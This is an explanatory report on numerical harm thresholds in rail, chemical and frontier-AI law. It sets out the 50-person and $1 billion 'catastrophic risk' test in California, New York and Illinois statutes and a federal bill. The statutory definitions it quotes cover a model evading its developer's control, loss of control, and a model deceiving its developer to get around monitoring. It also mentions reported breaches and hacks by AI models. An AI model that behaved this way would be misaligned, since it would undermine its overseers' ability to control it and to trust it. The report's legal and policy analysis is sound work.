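# Numerical harm thresholds in law and what AI statutes can borrow from them

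## What a numerical harm threshold does

A harm threshold is a number of deaths, injuries or dollars at which a legal duty, power or payment begins. Once an accident reaches the threshold, someone must report it to the government or can ask the government for money, while smaller accidents are mostly left to the people involved and their insurers. Laws on industrial accidents, cyber attacks, natural disasters and compensation use such thresholds. Recent laws in California, New York and Illinois for developers of the most powerful AI models also use them, set at harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage.

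Numerical thresholds do different things in different laws. Some determine whom a law covers. For example, a US chemical plant must run an accident prevention programme if it keeps more than a set amount of a listed substance on site. Others determine what a company must report. US officials also consider a storm's damage per resident of the state it hit when they advise on federal aid, and the law on nuclear accidents uses dollar figures to divide the cost between the plant's owner and the rest of the industry.

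A numerical harm threshold is more precise than a term like "serious accident," and it limits how many events must be reported. The US Federal Railroad Administration explained its own threshold in *Revision of Method for Calculating Monetary Threshold for Reporting Rail Equipment Accidents/Incidents* (2019), a proposal to change how it calculates the number. Without a threshold, railroads would have to report every minor event, but the agency needs some reports to have the data to deal with even the gravest safety problems.

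### One simple rule, taken apart

That rail rule is worth a close look, because it is short and still has all the parts that the harder laws have.

Railroads must report collisions, derailments, fires, explosions, "acts of God" and other events involving on-track equipment if the damage is high enough. Under the current text, from the Federal Railroad Administration's 2020 final rule, they count damage to on-track equipment, signals, track, track structures and roadbed, including the cost of labor and of new equipment and materials. They don't count damage to cargo or to houses beside the line, so a derailment that ruins a carload of televisions but barely dents the car could fall below the threshold. Deaths, injuries and collisions at road crossings come under separate reporting rules.

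For 2026, the damage must exceed $12,600, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Monetary Threshold Notice* (2025).

The aggregation rule determines whose losses are added together. The Federal Railroad Administration's *FRA Guide for Preparing Accident/Incident Reports* (2019) tells railroads to add up the damage to every railroad in the accident. Suppose two companies' trains collide and each company loses $7,000. Neither loss would reach the reporting threshold alone, but the combined $14,000 does, so both companies must report.

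The required causal link is loose. The event has to involve the operation of on-track equipment and "result in" the damage, but nobody has to be at fault. If a storm blows a standing train off the track, the railroad reports it like any other accident. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the railroad to state the cause under oath, and an employee it blames for human error may attach their own account, but the duty to report does not depend on establishing the cause.

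The guide's clearest rule on how sure the railroad must be covers injuries. If an injured worker is still off work when the form is due, the railroad makes a good-faith estimate of the remaining days of absence and files a correction later if the true count differs by 10 percent or more. This rule concerns days of absence, not dollars of damage, but reporting laws often follow the same pattern of estimating first and correcting later.

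The deadline is 30 days after the end of the month in which the accident happens, so a railroad has until April 30 to report a derailment on either March 1 or March 31.

Last, the number has to change as prices do, which lawyers call indexation. Under the current formula, the agency raises the old threshold by 40 percent of the growth in railroad maintenance wages plus 60 percent of the growth in an official price index for railroad equipment:

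New threshold = old threshold × [1 + 0.4 × (change in wage ÷ old wage) + 0.6 × (change in index ÷ old index)]

In the calculation for 2026, average wages had risen 4.8 percent, from $39.11 to $40.98 an hour, while the equipment index had barely changed, from 216.17 to 216.37. The formula raises the previous $12,400 by just under 2 percent, to about $12,644, which the agency rounds to the nearest $100, or $12,600.

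For years, the old formula divided the change in the equipment index by 100, the index's value in the base year of 1982, when it should have divided by the previous year's value. By 2018 the index stood at about 203, so the formula was counting each rise in equipment prices roughly twice. The error also accumulated, because each year's threshold was the starting point for the next. For 2018 the old formula produced $11,400, and the corrected one gave $10,000. The published figure was $10,700, because the Federal Railroad Administration had used its discretion to hold the threshold still in 2015 and 2016. As the agency explained in the proposal, indexation is meant to count the same real amount of damage each year, so that people can compare accident statistics over time. A threshold that rises too fast drops accidents from the record, while inflation pushes ever smaller accidents over a threshold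 that nobody adjusts.

The Federal Railroad Administration also estimated the cost of its reporting threshold. Near the threshold, each $100 accounts for about eight accidents a year, and a railroad spends $144 on each report, so lowering the threshold by $100 would cost the industry about $1,150 a year. The agency expected the corrected formula to add about 140 reports a year to an average of 1,850. It had to guess at part of this because railroads do not report accidents below the threshold. It assumed that the pattern just below the threshold was a mirror image of the pattern just above it. Any reporting threshold creates this problem, because the unreported incidents are the evidence needed to judge whether it is too high.

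### Harm that has happened and harm that might

Railroads apply the $12,600 test to damage that already exists, so even if the estimate is rough, an engineer can inspect and price something physical, such as a bent rail.

Other laws apply their numbers to harm that might happen. The chemical plant in the earlier example has not poisoned anyone, but it has duties because of the quantity it keeps in its tanks, which stands in for how bad a leak could be. The AI statutes also rely heavily on potential harm, since much of what they require is that developers deal with catastrophic risks before anything has gone wrong. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds for the misuse of AI on expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. On that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths counts the same as one certain death. The paper also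 separates the baseline, which is the harm that would have happened without AI, from the additional harm that AI makes possible. An engineer can't inspect expected harm directly, as they would a rail. It has to be estimated by modeling events that have not occurred, and two careful analysts may well disagree about it by a large factor.

The difference matters most for near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. A test of realised harm excludes all of them. An anonymous commenter on the rail rule objected to this and urged the Federal Railroad Administration to investigate every accident whatever its cost, because small incidents can be signs of systemic faults that end in catastrophe. The agency did not dispute the reasoning, but answered that it lacked the resources, that its inspectors already ask railroads about accidents below the threshold, and that a duty to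 report every accident was beyond the scope of that rulemaking.

These laws also contain scope thresholds, which use a feature such as a company's revenue, rather than harm, to decide who comes under a law or part of it. In the rail documents, a railroad with $20 million or less in inflation-adjusted annual revenue counts as a small entity, and the agency has to consider separately what a new rule will cost such companies. About 735 of the 784 railroads under the reporting rule qualify. The AI statutes set similar thresholds based on revenue and the computing power used to train a model. Because these thresholds don't measure harm, a statute may apply in full to a very large AI company that never hurts anybody but not to a small one whose product injures hundreds of people.

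### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The usual starting point for choosing between them is the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which treats the choice largely as a question of who does the work of settling what the law means, and when. Rules generally take more work to write because someone has to settle their content in advance. Standards take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the officials or judges who later assess what they did. Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted.

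The advantage of a rule over a standard therefore depends heavily on how often it is applied. Drafters write a rule once, while everyone who applies a standard has to work out what it requires each time. With 1,850 rail accidents a year, a dollar threshold saves enough work to justify developing the formula behind it. Catastrophes involving AI models would be rare, but the 50-person figure is still useful because developers, rather than courts, are its main users. They need it whenever they decide whether a danger in a new model is large enough to plan for, which they may do many times a year.

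*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), an encyclopedia entry, treats precision and timing separately. A rule can be as crude as a single dollar figure, or it can have a dozen measures with a separate number for each, so a numerical test is not necessarily simple. It can also still require judgment. Someone has to decide which injuries are serious before counting them, and the AI statutes combine their figures with a standard by requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

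Any fixed threshold produces errors in both directions, which lawyers call overinclusion and underinclusion. The federal statistics include a bump in a rail yard that happens to wreck expensive signalling equipment, though nobody will learn much from it. They omit a $3,000 derailment at a faulty switch, even though the next train over that switch may carry passengers. Standards also produce errors, but less visible ones, such as when two officials read the same words differently or a company guesses wrong about what an official will decide next year.

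*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) compares an AI law whose trigger is hard to apply with one whose thresholds can miss serious harm. The EU's AI Act counts any infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. To use that as a trigger, a developer would first have to list the obligations, decide what breaches each one, and work out how a breach would appear in its own data. California's SB 53 is clear enough to apply, but a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below both of its numerical thresholds. As a middle course, the paper points to the EU's rules for financial firms, which set several modest thresholds, for measures such as clients affected and hours of disruption, instead of one very high one.

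### Cliffs

A railroad must file the accident form for a derailment that costs $12,700 but not for one that costs $12,500. Viswanathan, in *The Hidden Costs of Cliff Effects in Regulatory Regimes*, uses "cliff effect" for this kind of jump, in which two parties in nearly identical positions face very different consequences because they fall on opposite sides of a line. Criminal law has many cliff effects. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, describes how a tiny change in the harm or in the offender's culpability can drastically alter the outcome, which is in tension with the idea that punishment should be proportionate.

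The incentive to stay below a threshold depends on the consequences of crossing it. Crossing the rail threshold means filing a form that costs $144, and few companies would go to much trouble to avoid that. The incentive is stronger where crossing brings audits, public disclosure or liability, and a company may respond by changing what it does or how it describes what happened. A chemical plant that keeps a smaller stock to stay under the limit is often doing what the law's drafters hoped for, though the result is less welcome if the plant merely moves the rest to a second site nearby. Nobody can arrange for an accident to do slightly less damage than the threshold, but whoever estimates the damage can choose the lower of two plausible figures or count one incident as two. A regulator would have a hard time noticing, because it never receives the cases that end up just under the threshold.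 It could look for a suspicious shortage of cases just above the threshold, or send inspectors to read the company's own records.

One remedy for the abrupt change at a threshold is a formula that increases the consequence gradually. A post on the forum LessWrong, *brackets are a bad way to regulate*, argues for formulas instead of brackets, and commenters there discuss drug laws that treat 4,999 grams and 5 kilograms as different categories of crime. One reply was that a formula works only for things that vary continuously, since a court cannot send somebody 90 percent of the way to jail. Both sides have a point, and whether a formula works depends on what the threshold triggers. A compensation fund can easily pay a little more for a little more harm. A reporting duty is harder to scale because a company either files a report or does not, although a law can still vary how soon the report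 is due and how much it must contain.

A legal test needs a figure for the harm, whether the test is sloped or stepped. Under the rail rule, that figure is easy to get because a derailment happens in one place on one day and damages property whose owners keep repair bills. Harm involving an AI model may have none of these features. If criminals use a model to defraud thousands of people over a year, the law needs a rule for whether the losses count as one harm or thousands of small ones. If the same criminals would have managed a good part of the fraud without the model, the law also needs a rule for how much of the loss to assign to it. Finally, the law needs to specify what a developer should do while the figures are uncertain, whether in the first days after an attack, when nobody knows how many people it has hurt, or before a release, when there is only a probability of harm.

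## The 50-person and $1 billion test in AI laws

Three US states have put almost the same definition of "catastrophic risk" into law. California was first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would add a federal version with the same 50-person and $1 billion figures. All four texts cover developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserve their heavier duties for the largest developers.

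### What the definition contains

The other three texts closely follow California's wording, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, gives in full. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a large enough harm. The harm is large enough if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or if property damage and losses come to more than $1 billion. It has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

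- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The same test appears in New York's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, and in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

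Deaths and serious injuries are counted together. An incident that kills 3 people and seriously injures 48 meets the test, but one that kills 50 and injures nobody does not. Property damage is counted separately, so an attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of equipment meets neither threshold. None of the four texts defines "serious injury", although the definition could easily decide a case. If a gas release kills 10 people and sends 200 to hospital for a night, the developer has to decide for itself whether the 200 count as seriously injured.

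"Property" includes intangible property, so a stolen trade secret can count as well as a burnt building. Every text excludes falls in the value of equity, meaning shares and other stakes in a company. Without that exclusion, the $1 billion figure would be almost meaningless for large listed companies. If a cyberattack on a company worth $3 trillion takes even a tenth of a percent off its share price, shareholders lose $3 billion. It is less clear whether lost sales count. A retailer whose website is knocked offline for a month loses income, but the attacker has neither damaged nor taken anything the retailer owned.

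The list of conduct can rule out a case that easily passes the dollar test. Suppose a criminal gang gets a model to write malicious software, and the gang then plans and directs an attack that does $3 billion of damage. This probably doesn't qualify under the three state laws, because humans supervised the attack and the item on weapons covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close much of the gap by adding cyber weapons to that item. It would also replace expert-level assistance with "assistance that is not publicly available", so the test would be whether people could have got the help elsewhere, however good it was.

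All four texts also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form from other sources, from lawful federal government activity, and from combinations of the model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### Where the figures came from

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier tried to pass SB 1047. That bill dealt with "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, but it did not define how many casualties counted as "mass". Newsom vetoed it in 2024. His published objections were mostly to the scope threshold, which covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

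In July 2025, SB 53's headcount threshold was higher than it is now. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, gives the test as more than 100 people or more than $1 billion. The harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a model's assistance in a cyberattack counted as qualifying conduct. By the committee's second analysis, in September, the bill had lowered the headcount to 50, required a single incident, stopped counting assistance in a cyberattack, and excluded lost equity value.

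Nobody seems to have published a reason for either headcount. The closest is a remark in the July analysis that with so high a threshold "only the most dire situations are captured". That is a reason for a large number, but it would fit 50 or 500 equally well. The September analysis has no such remark and does not explain the change from 100 to 50 where it discusses the definition. Its list of amendments that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns includes the equity exclusion but not the new headcount, which makes sense because halving the headcount widened the bill.

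The committee did explain its choice of conduct, arguing that each act on the list would have needed expert knowledge before frontier models existed. This followed the advice of a group of experts Newsom had commissioned after the veto, who recommended that policymakers concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. The amounts, by contrast, look like round numbers. The committee's own summaries also misstate the test slightly, describing catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 (earlier, 100) deaths and leaving out injuries.

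New York's first RAISE text also started at 100 people. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, it covered events that kill or seriously injure at least that many or do at least $1 billion in property damage. It barred developers from releasing a model that they determined would create an unreasonable risk of such an event, as described in *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* by the legislative tracking firm MultiState.

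Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it. She had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or else veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). She said the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, adopted California's definition, including the 50-person figure. Illinois then adopted the same words. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence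 Safety Measures Act* (2026).

The headcount threshold fell in both California and New York while most of the rest of each bill got weaker. California dropped its plan for compulsory audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York dropped its ban on risky releases. It also cut its penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Developers may have had no reason to fight the lower threshold because the main consequence of crossing it was more paperwork, but this is a guess.

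The $1 billion threshold divided by the 50-person threshold gives $20 million of property damage for each person killed or seriously injured, up from $10 million in California's July text. The drafters seem likely never to have compared the two figures. If they had meant both to mark equally grave events, the change would mean that they doubled the weight of a person relative to property in two months.

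### What developers must do because of it

Most of the duties do not involve counting victims. California requires a large frontier developer, meaning one whose revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework sets out protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the company's own thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk.

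Suppose a developer judges that a model able to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent could contribute to more than 50 deaths. It would then test each new model for that ability and add safeguards to any model that has it. The developer uses the statutory figure to decide which abilities to test for. The tests measure what the model can do, so testers don't have to estimate a death toll.

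Several other duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California and Illinois also protect employees working on safety who report a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

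New York's duties are much the same, and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. Illinois developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish a framework, and the audits start that day.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. The other two states have the same limit for a first violation and a $3 million limit for later ones. The penalties do not apply to a company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million, even though it has the same duty to report incidents. Only the state attorney general can bring a case.

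None of the three laws prohibits a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, and none makes it pay for the harm. New York's law expressly leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible. The consequences of an error in the figures are therefore limited. If 50 is the wrong number, some companies write too much or too little about certain dangers.

### Incidents that need much less harm

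For reporting, the laws use a second term, "critical safety incident". In the three states it covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), or changing or copying them, if death or bodily injury results;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk;
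- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has come true.

A single injury is therefore enough to require a report of stolen weights or lost control, and deception can be reportable without any injury. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of stolen weights or lost control even when nobody is hurt.

| Law | Theft of weights, or loss of control | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
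| California SB 53 | Only with death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Only with death or bodily injury | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only with death or bodily injury | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Always | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

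The deadlines also start at different times. In California, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Under the other texts, it runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which may be days before it is sure. All four texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and in that case the developer must alert the police or, under the state laws, another suitable authority. As under the rail rule, a developer can correct its report later.

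The list probably leaves out some deadly misuse of AI models. Suppose terrorists use an ordinary account to get expert help from a model, make a chemical weapon and kill 20 people. Nobody has stolen the weights, the developer has not lost control of the model, and the model has deceived nobody. The attack could only count as harm from a catastrophic risk that came true, which on the most natural reading requires more than 50 victims. The developer might well call the police anyway, but these laws probably don't oblige it to. They set a low threshold for reporting theft and loss of control, but only the high one for deliberate misuse, which is the first item in the definition of catastrophic risk. The federal bill has the same gap.

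California's drafters chose the injury requirement deliberately. In the July text, theft of weights was reportable in itself, and loss of control was reportable even if it damaged only property. The committee's September list of concessions includes limiting some incidents to those that "actually result in harm". As a result, many near misses will not be reported to the state. Ghaffary (2026) wrote in the Bloomberg story *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* that a series of breaches and hacks by AI models that year had raised fears of something much worse. If a model breaks into a company's computers and injures nobody, the incident is not reportable as a loss of control in any of the three states. It would be reportable under the federal bill if it amounts to "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

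### Which figures officials can change

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the computing threshold by regulation, as well as the revenue and spending thresholds that sort developers into classes. A "large" developer would have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The Under Secretary would have to review these thresholds at least every two years, taking account of inflation, training costs and advances in efficiency.

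All of these are scope thresholds. The procedure does not cover the 50 people or the $1 billion, so only Congress could change them. The Under Secretary can raise the scope thresholds but cannot lower them. Yet the California committee had pointed out that more efficient training may reduce the computing power needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. If that happens, the computing threshold would need to come down.

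The state laws also have no procedure for adjusting the harm figures. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of the law in their annual reports. New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules to carry out the act. It might use that power to define serious injury, but it could hardly use it to replace a number set by the legislature.

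Inflation will therefore reduce the real value of the dollar threshold. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $1 billion in 20 years will buy what about $550 million buys now. This slow erosion matters less here than it would for the rail statistics, because companies use the test mainly to decide what to plan for, and a legislature could adjust the figure occasionally. Inflation does not affect the 50-person threshold.

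### Europe's rule and the companies' own figures

The EU's AI Act sets no numerical threshold for a "serious incident." Article 3 defines the term as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

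Like the critical safety incident in the American laws, this term decides what a company must report. One death is enough in either system, but the EU rule also covers the 20 deaths in the chemical attack above, since the model need only have led to them indirectly. The drawback is uncertainty about smaller harms. A company that has caused a $300,000 loss has to judge whether the harm is "serious", and two companies may judge differently. The EU does use a number to decide which models pose systemic risk. Its default threshold is 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure.

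Developers' own safety policies mostly address far larger disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. These dollar figures are at least a hundred times the statutory one, and OpenAI's covers economic damage in general, a much broader category than property damage.

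The difference may not matter in practice for biological weapons. A model that could help someone kill thousands could also help them kill 51, and the same tests would find the ability. The difference matters more for theft and extortion, where a $2 billion loss is easier to imagine than a $200 billion one. A company that planned only for its own definition of severe harm could leave such losses out of its framework and fail to meet California's law.

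Public statements can create a similar problem. If a company uses "catastrophic" to mean thousands of deaths, its claim that its model poses no catastrophic risk could still be false under a law whose threshold is 51 people.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Its text is dated July 22, 2026, and Congress had not passed it when a rival proposal from Anthropic became public in October.

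The harm figures would have a larger role under the bill than they do under the state laws. Besides the framework and the reports, the bill would require very large developers to hire an independent organisation, licensed by the government, to assess at least every six months whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Because of the 50-person threshold, a substantial chance of an attack with 60 victims would count against the model, but the same chance of an attack with 40 victims would not. Benefits of any size could count in its favour.

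Anthropic's draft would attach an even heavier consequence to the same numbers. According to Ghaffary, relying on Politico's account of the draft, the government could block a model's release if it found an imminent risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely.

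If a company challenged such a block in court, a judge might have to decide whether a future incident would hurt more than 50 people, and the company might have spent billions of dollars on the model. The state disclosure laws don't require anyone to settle that question, because a developer that is unsure whether an attack would have 30 victims or 80 can include the danger in its framework.

The company would not tell Ghaffary how widely it had circulated the draft or how lawmakers had received it. The Trump administration had until then rejected calls for more oversight. The state laws are also at risk, because an executive order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the California and New York acts could be prime targets.

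## Chemical rules that count quantities

In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people who lived nearby. A later leak at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to prevent such accidents. Under the two sets of federal rules that followed, a plant must run an accident prevention programme once it holds a certain weight of a dangerous chemical, even if it has never had a leak.

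The threshold quantity is a weight, which is easy to check because a plant manager only has to know how much of the chemical is in the tanks. But the rules work only as well as that weight predicts harm to people nearby.

### How the EPA chose its quantities

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program, which protects people outside the plant. Its threshold quantities date from the EPA's *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994). Congress had named 16 chemicals for the list, including chlorine, ammonia and methyl isocyanate, and left the agency to add enough others to reach at least 100.

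The EPA started with 360 substances that the government already classed as extremely hazardous, mostly because a small dose had killed half the animals in a laboratory test. It then removed solids and slow-evaporating liquids, which are unlikely to drift off-site if they spill. To decide which liquids to remove, it set a cut-off for vapor pressure, a measure of how readily a liquid evaporates. It first proposed 0.5 millimeters of mercury, then raised the cut-off to 10, about half the vapor pressure of water at room temperature. Raising it removed 18 chemicals.

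The EPA also considered accident records, though they were not always reliable. It had proposed listing sulfuric acid, which barely evaporates, because of reports that clouds of it had drifted off site. Companies replied that some of those clouds came from oleum, a fuming mixture of sulfuric acid and sulfur trioxide. The agency dropped sulfuric acid and listed oleum instead.

The EPA set the quantities by scoring each toxic chemical on how poisonous it is and how easily it gets into the air. Chemicals with similar scores share one of seven thresholds: 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 or 20,000 pounds. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, has a threshold of 500 pounds. The threshold is 2,500 pounds for chlorine and 20,000 pounds for chloroform.

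The scores rank chemicals, but they don't predict how many people a leak would kill. The ends of the scale came from commercial practice. A drum holds roughly 500 pounds, and 20,000 pounds is an amount that plants typically handle. The agency did work back from a physical effect for explosives, which are no longer on the list, choosing 5,000 pounds because a blast of that size could kill people beyond the fence.

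Some commenters wanted the quantities to vary with local conditions, such as population density or the plant's safety equipment. The EPA refused, partly because chlorine and ammonia have so many uses that no formula could cover them all. It left local conditions to a later stage, in which only plants above the threshold have to do the difficult calculation of modeling their worst possible leak. If that leak would not reach any place where the public might be, and no leak in the past five years has caused harm off site, the plant gets the lightest of three sets of duties.

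### One gas, three thresholds

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a separate rule for the same kinds of plant. OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* sets the threshold for chlorine at 1,500 pounds, compared with the EPA's 2,500.

Part of the reason is that the two agencies protect different people. Workers stand closer to the tanks than neighbours do. The agencies also used different methods. In the preamble to its rule, OSHA (1992) explains that it used a Gaussian dispersion model, which estimates how a plume of gas thins out as the wind carries it away. In the standard form of the model, the concentration at ground level directly downwind of a leak is:

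C = Q ÷ (π × u × σy × σz)

Here Q is the rate at which gas escapes, u is the wind speed, and σy and σz measure how far the plume has spread sideways and upwards. OSHA assumed a steady one-hour leak at ground level in a built-up area, with a wind of 4.3 meters per second. At 100 meters the plume would have spread about 16 meters sideways and 14 upwards. A leak of 1,500 pounds of chlorine over an hour is about 190 grams a second, so the formula gives about 63 milligrams per cubic meter, or 22 parts per million. An hour at around that level can be life-threatening. OSHA also rounded its results, mostly upwards, to make the rule simpler.

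The gap is far wider for methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal. Its threshold is 250 pounds under OSHA's workplace rule and 10,000 under the EPA's. Methyl isocyanate is a liquid at room temperature, and much of the difference probably comes from OSHA's assumption that everything that escapes becomes vapor. The EPA's score gives a chemical a higher threshold if it evaporates more slowly.

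Many companies wanted the EPA to copy OSHA's thresholds. The EPA's proposal set lower thresholds than OSHA's for 15 chemicals, which commenters found odd because workers face the more immediate danger. The agency answered that Congress had told it which factors to consider and that it needed a method it could apply to chemicals added later. But it widened its scale, and now only methyl chloride has a lower threshold under the EPA's rule than under OSHA's.

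In the European Union, the main duties for chlorine begin at 10 tonnes, or about 22,000 pounds. A site with 5 tonnes of chlorine and no significant amount of any other hazardous substance is therefore below the European threshold but has more than four times the EPA's threshold amount.

Both American chemical figures come with a published method, while nobody seems to have published a reason for the headcounts in the AI statutes. The regulators still disagreed, but a company that thinks a threshold is wrong can at least see which assumption to challenge. Anyone can also petition the EPA, with supporting data, to add a chemical to its list or remove one.

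### Adding up one chemical

A threshold quantity needs an aggregation rule because a site may keep the same chemical in several places. The American rules count the amount in one "process" at one time. Vessels count as a single process if they are interconnected or are located where the same release could involve them. The current wording is in the *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* on the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulations.

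Chlorine often comes in containers that hold 2,000 pounds. A private waterworks with one of these is above the workplace threshold but below the EPA's. If it puts a second container beside the first, the process holds 4,000 pounds and both rules apply. If it keeps the second in a separate building far enough away, the EPA's rule does not apply. The regulation doesn't specify a distance, so an engineer has to judge whether one accident could reach both containers.

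The EPA also considered counting the total amount on the whole site or the amount used in a year. A site total could include tanks that would never fail together. Annual use is an even worse guide to how much could escape, since a plant that uses 100,000 pounds of chlorine a year in small deliveries may never have more than 2,000 pounds on site.

A plant can ignore a listed chemical that makes up less than 1 percent of a mixture by weight. For example, a tank of 300,000 pounds of solution containing 0.9 percent of a toxic chemical holds 2,700 pounds of that chemical, none of which counts. At 1 percent or more, the plant counts the weight of the toxic chemical alone, unless it can show that the chemical would barely evaporate from the mixture. If a flammable mixture as a whole is highly flammable, its entire weight counts, so 12,000 pounds of a mixture that is only 5 percent listed chemical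 can pass the 10,000-pound threshold.

The EPA reasoned that a flammable mixture is itself demonstrably dangerous, whereas a diluted poison may not have been tested to see whether it is still toxic enough to list.

A threshold for chemical releases needs a time period as well as a quantity. The Superfund law (the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, or CERCLA) sets a "reportable quantity" for each hazardous substance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification requirements* (1998), the person in charge of a site must call the National Response Center immediately on learning that this much has escaped "in any 24-hour period". According to the EPA, the call lets officials decide whether to respond.

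For some toxic wastes, the reportable quantity is 100 pounds in any 24-hour period. If a valve leaks 60 pounds at 11 p.m. and another 50 at 1 a.m., the operator has to report the leak, because the count does not reset at midnight. But a valve that leaks a steady 4 pounds an hour loses only 96 pounds in any 24 hours, so it could release about 35,000 pounds in a year without ever reaching the reportable quantity. The 24-hour window suits emergencies, where the danger comes from a large release at once, but a law about slow poisoning would need a much longer one.

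### Adding different chemicals

The American rules set a separate threshold for each listed toxic chemical and do not add the quantities of different chemicals together. A plant could therefore hold ten different toxic chemicals, each just below its threshold, and stay outside both programmes. Flammable liquids and gases are a partial exception, since OSHA sets a single 10,000-pound threshold for the whole class.

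European law closes this gap. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III after an Italian town that a 1976 dioxin release contaminated, divides each amount by its own limit and adds the results:

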